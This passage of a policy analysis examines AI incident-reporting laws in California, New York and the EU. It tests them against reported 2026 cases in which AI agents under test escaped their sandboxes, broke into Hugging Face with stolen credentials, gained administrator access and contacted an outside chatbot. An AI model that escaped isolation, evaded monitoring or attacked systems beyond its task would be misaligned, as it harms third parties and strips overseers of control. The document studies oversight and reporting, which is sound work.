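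Other developers can learn from the details too. Matias and Zhang write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that after OpenAI's hacking incident in summer 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not been discovered or disclosed before. Those companies could not have learned what to look for from a total in an annual summary. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting, partly because of the risks from AI agents and openly available models.

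### Between secrecy and publication

*Secure research access* would help calibration most. The US Census Bureau already lets approved researchers study confidential data on businesses and households in secure facilities, and its staff check the results before releasing them. An AI regulator could offer the same access to incident reports and usage returns. Researchers would see the companies' names and the real tiers, and could ask questions the officials had not thought of.

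Even a checked result might identify a company. If only Company D had a tier as strict as "Restricted", a finding that the strictest tier failed most often would point to Company D. The researchers might have to publish a vaguer conclusion, such as that they had found no clear difference between tiers. The regulator would also need a firm legal basis for admitting the researchers. The two states could perhaps hire them as temporary staff under current law, but employees have less freedom than independent academics to choose their questions and publish unwelcome answers.

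California may be creating another route. Random Lengths News reports that the governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on independent organisations that verify AI safety and one on a register of AI auditors. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could check whether the developer's incident reports describe its safeguards correctly. Auditors usually examine one company at a time, so someone would still have to combine their findings.

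*Delayed release* would suit California's reasons for secrecy, which weaken with time. A report can't compromise the response to an incident that ended three years ago, and a description of an old filter is of little use to attackers once every developer has replaced it. A regulator could publish reports after a fixed period unless a company showed that a particular passage was still dangerous. The reports would arrive too late to improve the tier they described, but they would show how accurate the developer's expectations had been. In the EU, the regulator would have to avoid deleting the reports before publication.

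*Common tier categories* would hide the distinctive names. In the invented example, officials might classify Amber, Guarded and Band 4 as lower tiers, and Red and Restricted as higher ones. The published table would show four incidents in the lower tiers and two in the higher. If both groups had equal exposure and were equally safe, the higher tiers would still have two or fewer of the six incidents about 34% of the time, so the public would learn little about whether the higher tiers were safer.

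A company in the table could still identify another company's incident. Company A knows that one of the two higher-tier incidents was its own. If only Companies A and D have higher tiers, Company A can work out that the other incident was Company D's. For this reason, statistical agencies often require at least three businesses in a published cell. Under that rule, the office would have to withhold the figure for the higher tiers, and readers would lose the comparison again. Common categories would work better if California widened its reporting duty and the office had 60 incidents to classify instead of six.

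Officials would also have to decide which companies' tiers were equivalent. Classifying incidents by the safeguard that failed would avoid this problem and hide the tier names equally well.

It would be easiest to start by publishing the causes of incidents without the number of incidents. NASA does this in aviation with a monthly bulletin, *Callback*, which prints extracts from pilots' reports without identifying the pilots. An AI regulator might write: "A user obtained prohibited instructions by spreading a request over several conversations. The developer's filter checked each conversation separately." Readers would not learn which company had the problem. Before publishing, the regulator should privately warn other developers and wait until the affected developer has fixed the weakness.

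New York could publish such notices under its broad power to include safety information in the annual summary, and Article 78 lets European authorities issue warnings. California's law is less helpful because it requires "aggregated" information, and a description of one failure is not an aggregate. Cal OES might have to wait to publish a notice until several incidents had the same cause.

Officials or approved researchers would still need the full reports to calculate failure rates.

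## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of the rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had ordered the attack, and the victim was real, so this looks like the kind of event an incident law should record. The public documents about it let readers check whether the three laws required a report and how much an analyst could learn from one.

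### The breaches at Hugging Face and three other organisations

Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own agents. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find the test's answers there. OpenAI had told them to hack within the test, but not to attack a real company.

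Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested they were connected with tests of hacking ability. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realised its own test was the source.

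Anthropic disclosed three breaches of outside organisations the same month. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes Claude models breaking out of their test environments. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) instead attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests, dating back to April. It names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

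The two descriptions would lead to different entries in an incident record. If Anthropic's mistake left a test connected to the internet, the isolation was absent, whereas at OpenAI it existed and failed. A checklist before each test might prevent the first problem, but the second needs a stronger design.

### Which safeguards were active

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. Testers need to remove refusals because a model that refuses to hack would score low however capable it was. On 26 August, OpenAI described the main model involved as an internal research model with reduced safeguards, so it is unclear whether the model still refused some requests.

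The isolated environment and the monitoring of the agents were therefore the safeguards that should have prevented the attack. The isolation failed, but the monitoring is harder to classify. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, so that part of the monitoring was absent. California also alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. If so, some monitoring was working, but the people responsible for acting on it failed to do so.

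OpenAI's public filters weren't running during the breach, so it is poor evidence about how well that safeguard tier protects the public. The breach does show that the models could do serious damage without filters, which is a reason to have good ones, but not how often an ordinary user could get past them.

It is much better evidence about the safeguards on internal testing. A developer that expected its isolation to hold during a test like this one would have to revise that expectation after a single failure.

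A later incident allows a rough comparison. After July, OpenAI tightened isolation, restricted internet access and increased monitoring. On 20 September, an agent in a training run still left its environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's account of California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

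| Safeguard | July | September, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals to carry out cyberattacks | Off or reduced | Unknown |
| Isolation | Failed | Failed |
| Detection | Hugging Face noticed first | OpenAI noticed within minutes |
| Response | Hugging Face stopped the attack | Reviewers acted after about two hours |

Detection seems to have improved, while isolation failed again and the response was slow. Two incidents can't establish a trend, and the agents were doing different tasks. But an analyst who saw only the label "loss of control" for both would miss the apparent improvement.

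### Whether California required a report

SB 53's conditions on weight theft and loss of control both require a death or injury. Public accounts of the Hugging Face breach mention neither, so the breach does not meet those conditions.

The condition about catastrophic risk comes closer to being met. It lists three kinds of conduct, and the agents engaged in two of them, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of their developer's control. But nobody has suggested losses near $1 billion. Even on the broad reading, under which any actual harm is enough, there must have been a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe. California could argue that there was, because an attacker inside a popular model repository might have tampered with software that many companies use. OpenAI could reply that its agents were looking for test answers and did not tamper with any such software.

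The remaining condition concerns a model that deceives its developer, and it needs no harm at all. There is a reasonable case that it applied:

- The agents got past OpenAI's own controls and gained access rights inside its research network that it had not given them. A program that uses such rights misleads a computer system about what it may do.
- OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing until after the attack.
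- The company later called the breach a "warning shot", which suggests that it revealed more danger than the company had assumed.

The case against seems stronger on the public facts. Exploiting a weakness is not the same as deceiving someone, and OpenAI may have been unaware because its monitoring was poor rather than because the agents concealed their actions. The clearest deception, the use of stolen credentials, was aimed at Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. OpenAI could also argue that the breach did not demonstrate an *increased* risk, because it already knew that the models were dangerous. California's lawsuit would support that argument, since the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous.

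The agents' logs could change this assessment. If they showed that an agent had falsified a record or disguised its traffic to avoid OpenAI's monitors, the condition would probably apply. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general quoted a press report that earlier tests had "yielded cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected". The quotation doesn't identify who or what disconnected them, which matters because an agent that secretly disabled its own monitor might well meet the condition, while an engineer's mistake would not count as deception by a model.

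Another incident in California's lawsuit fits the condition better than the Hugging Face breach. The state alleges that swarms of experimental agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Because the target was the developer, the main question would be whether the agents used deception to get in.

SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests. KQED also says no report was required because the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In the statute's text on AGORA, the exclusion applies only to the deception condition, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. It could argue that the exclusion applies because hacking always involves subverting controls, but if the same test had injured someone, it would have had to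 report the injury.

### Whether European law covers the breach

None of the four harms in Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act clearly occurred. Public accounts describe no serious harm to anyone's health and no irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Investigating an intrusion and replacing stolen credentials costs money, but it is unsettled whether that loss counts as serious harm to property.

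That leaves the breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which could include data protection. The case for such a breach is weak for Hugging Face if the agents read only material about hacking tests. It would be stronger for some of the other incidents California alleges. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. If agents read patients' records in an EU country, the provider would struggle to argue that no such obligation was involved.

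The Code of Practice makes a report more likely, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company is a natural example. But as with the theft of model weights, a provider could argue that a deadline in a voluntary code can't add a fifth harm to the Act's list.

OpenAI might also argue that Article 55 does not cover an internal research model that it never placed on the European market. The Code requires developers to report incidents that occur before a model's release, but it is unclear whether this includes models they never intend to release. This argument would be weaker if a public model also contributed. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two models under test as unreleased.

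Even if the duty applied, the Commission had no power to enforce it until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. A similar breach today could lead to a fine.

### A similar event in New York from 2027

New York's RAISE Act would probably not require a report of a similar breach either, because its four conditions are the same as California's. The Act requires a report when a developer reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred, but this lower standard of certainty would matter only if there were signs that someone had been hurt or that a model had deceived its developer.

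The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have been much more likely to apply, because it covered some failures of technical controls even without harm. The 2026 amendment removed that provision, which was the one that best fitted the most prominent AI incident of that year. OpenAI's isolation was a technical control, and its failure allowed an autonomous cyberattack. The company could still have denied that the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm, but it could not have relied on the absence of injuries.

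The Act also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A research model that a company trains and tests only in California might be outside the law, unless an attack on a computer in New York counts as operating there.

According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had likely carried out the attack. If a report had been compulsory everywhere, it would have been due on 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the European Code and 4 August in California. All three deadlines run from when the developer learned of the attack, which was 11 days after the earliest recorded action, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a shorter deadline.

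### Whether OpenAI filed a report

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, according to KQED. The statement does not mention California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) or the EU's AI Office, so it does not show whether OpenAI filed an incident report with either.

If the two offices say nothing, that would not prove the opposite, because the law protects the reports they receive. California's annual summary may not answer the question either, because it will be anonymous and cover only incidents that officials have reviewed.

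### Filling in the minimum record

The public documents contain more than California's reporting form would have asked for. The table compares them with the minimum record for calibration.

| Item | Public information | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agents under test broke into Hugging Face | Little |
| Date | About 9 to 13 July 2026 | Little |
| Severity | Five customer datasets accessed; no injury mentioned | Full cost to Hugging Face |
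| Model version | GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model | Names or versions of the unreleased models, and what each did |
| Safeguards in force | Cyber filters off or reduced; isolation in place | Exact settings for each model, and which monitors were running |
| Failed or absent | Filters absent or reduced; isolation failed; monitoring inadequate | Separate findings for each monitor |
| Exposure | None that gives a rate | Number of comparable tests or agent-hours |

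The number of models involved in the breach is uncertain. CBS News refers to two, KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three, and OpenAI mentioned several in its August account, with the internal research model as the main one. An analyst could not assign the breach to a tier on this evidence, because the models may have had different safeguards.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). That is about 58% of the agents in a single incident. The number of agents does not measure exposure, because they exchanged messages and files and so were not independent trials. To estimate how often tests go wrong, an analyst would need to know how many similar tests ended without an escape.

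Only OpenAI could supply that number. The attorneys general's letter quotes people familiar with the company's methods, who said it ran several evaluations at once and that these produced more data than employees could easily follow. The number would therefore be large, and the company might have to reconstruct it from its logs.

Most of the information in the table also exists because the victim went public. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew about its own role, and both companies later published technical accounts. If agents had broken into a small firm with no security team, there might be no public record.

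### California's lawsuit and the 80 incidents

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its testing of advanced models. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim depends on whether the Hugging Face breach was a reportable incident under SB 53.

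Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office had opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). So the state got its largest count of AI incidents from an investigation of one company rather than from routine incident reports.

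No court has tested the allegation, and the descriptions of it are not equivalent, since a loss of control need not be an attack on anyone. As IBTimes UK points out, these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may resemble the September incident, in which an agent contacted a chatbot, while others may be as serious as the one at Hugging Face.

The state alleges that OpenAI has withheld the details that would settle this. It says the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents only in general terms. The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details about all the incidents it knows of.

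OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told journalists that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his examples: OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases. He added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

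He also objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. KPBS reports some support for this: Anthropic and Meta have both found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But we can't tell from the count whether OpenAI's record is better or worse than theirs, because the other companies have not published comparable figures.

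With a count of 80, the Poisson model gives a 95% interval of about 63 to 100 for the expected number. That is far more precise than an estimate based on the one or two reports a year that a harm-based law might produce. But an analyst can't turn the count into a rate without the exposure, which is the number of comparable tests OpenAI ran, and that figure is missing. The rate of lost control would be 0.8% if OpenAI ran 10,000 tests, but only eight per million if it ran ten million.

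The dates and safeguards are equally important. Suppose that 50 of the incidents happened before OpenAI tightened its safeguards and 30 afterwards. The incident rate per test fell by 40% if the company ran the same number of tests in both periods, but rose by 20% if it ran half as many in the second. Better monitoring in the second period could distort either comparison.

IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time California sued. At most about a third of the incidents known to the company were therefore public. This share gives an idea of how much an analyst who relied on public disclosures would miss, even at a company that has promised to lean towards disclosure. It isn't the reporting probability, because it leaves out incidents the company never noticed.

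### From OpenAI's proposal to the governor's order

In an August post quoted by Engadget, OpenAI wrote that California should amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections throughout a model's development to stop models from getting round a company's internal controls.

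The proposal would fix the weakness that mattered most in July, since a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. The word "could" might also cover failed attempts, so developers would find more near misses. But the quoted passage doesn't require developers to tell the state what their monitoring finds. Its definition is also narrow and might not cover an agent that escaped and contacted a public chatbot, as in September, because that may not compromise anyone's confidential information.

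Governor Gavin Newsom addressed reporting more directly the following month in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). According to CalMatters, he used the order to ask state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. The order's recitals refer to agents that worked "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols.

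How useful the reports are for calibration depends on where that range begins. If it starts with successful attacks on other organisations, Cal OES would hear about the Hugging Face breach but not about an agent that OpenAI caught at the edge of its test environment. If it includes every escape, Cal OES would receive many of the near misses that show how well isolation works. But 80 reports on the present form would give officials only 80 dates and short descriptions. They could count the incidents but not calculate a failure rate for any safeguard.

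### The November recommendations

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. The Government Operations Agency produced it in consultation with Cal OES and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals. The table contains assessments of the proposals most relevant to incident data, based on the two outlets' descriptions.

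| Proposal | Near misses | Safeguard status | Exposure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report more kinds of safety incident to government agencies | Yes, if escapes without harm count | Only with new fields on the form | No | Officials |
| Report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days | No | No | No | Officials, sooner |
| Give regulators independent verifiers' unredacted findings | Possibly | Probably | Possibly | Officials |
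| Protect contractors and former employees who report problems | Possibly | Possibly | No | Officials |
| Disclose the computing power used to automate AI development | No | No | Partly | Depends on who receives the figures |
| Have Cal OES investigate after each emergency shutdown order | No | Probably | No | Lessons through updated guidance |

The 48-hour deadline would be stricter than New York's 72 hours. It would help officials respond to emergencies but could make first reports less informative, because a developer may not know after two days which safeguard failed. Unless the legislature also required follow-up reports, as the European Code does, the shorter deadline could leave analysts with guesses instead of findings in more cases.

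Independent verification is more promising. The proposed organisations would have enough access to assess models throughout training, development and deployment. They could see which filters a developer had switched off for a test and check whether the test's isolation worked, even in a year without a reportable incident. An official who received their unredacted findings could fill in the rows that are still incomplete for Hugging Face.

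The value of those findings would depend on the verifiers' independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. The report recommends licensing the verifiers and considering whether the state should assign them to companies. State assignment would reduce the pressure and might also make results from different companies easier to compare if the state required the same tests.

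Extending whistleblower protection to contractors fills a gap in current law, which mostly excludes them. Contractors who test models are well placed to notice that an agent has left its environment.

The disclosure of computing power comes closest to providing a denominator. If a developer reported how much computing its agents used for AI development each month, an analyst could divide the number of escapes during that work by that amount. The rate would be crude, because a long calculation may give an agent fewer opportunities to escape than many short tasks. It would also leave out the Hugging Face breach, which occurred in a test of hacking ability rather than in automated AI development. To allow comparisons between tiers, the developer would have to break down the computing total by the safeguards in force, and CalMatters mentions no such breakdown.

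An investigation after a shutdown order would require Cal OES to identify lessons from the case and update its safety guidance, so other developers could learn from the failure without seeing the confidential report. But such an order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Hugging Face stopped the July attack before OpenAI knew about it, so there might have been no shutdown to order and no investigation.

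None of these descriptions mentions access for independent researchers, or a regular count of requests or tests for each set of safeguards. The verifiers might collect some of this information, but only if the state's standards required it.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, which would give them little more than two weeks. If they miss the deadline, the next governor may take up the proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges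 January Action*, 2026).
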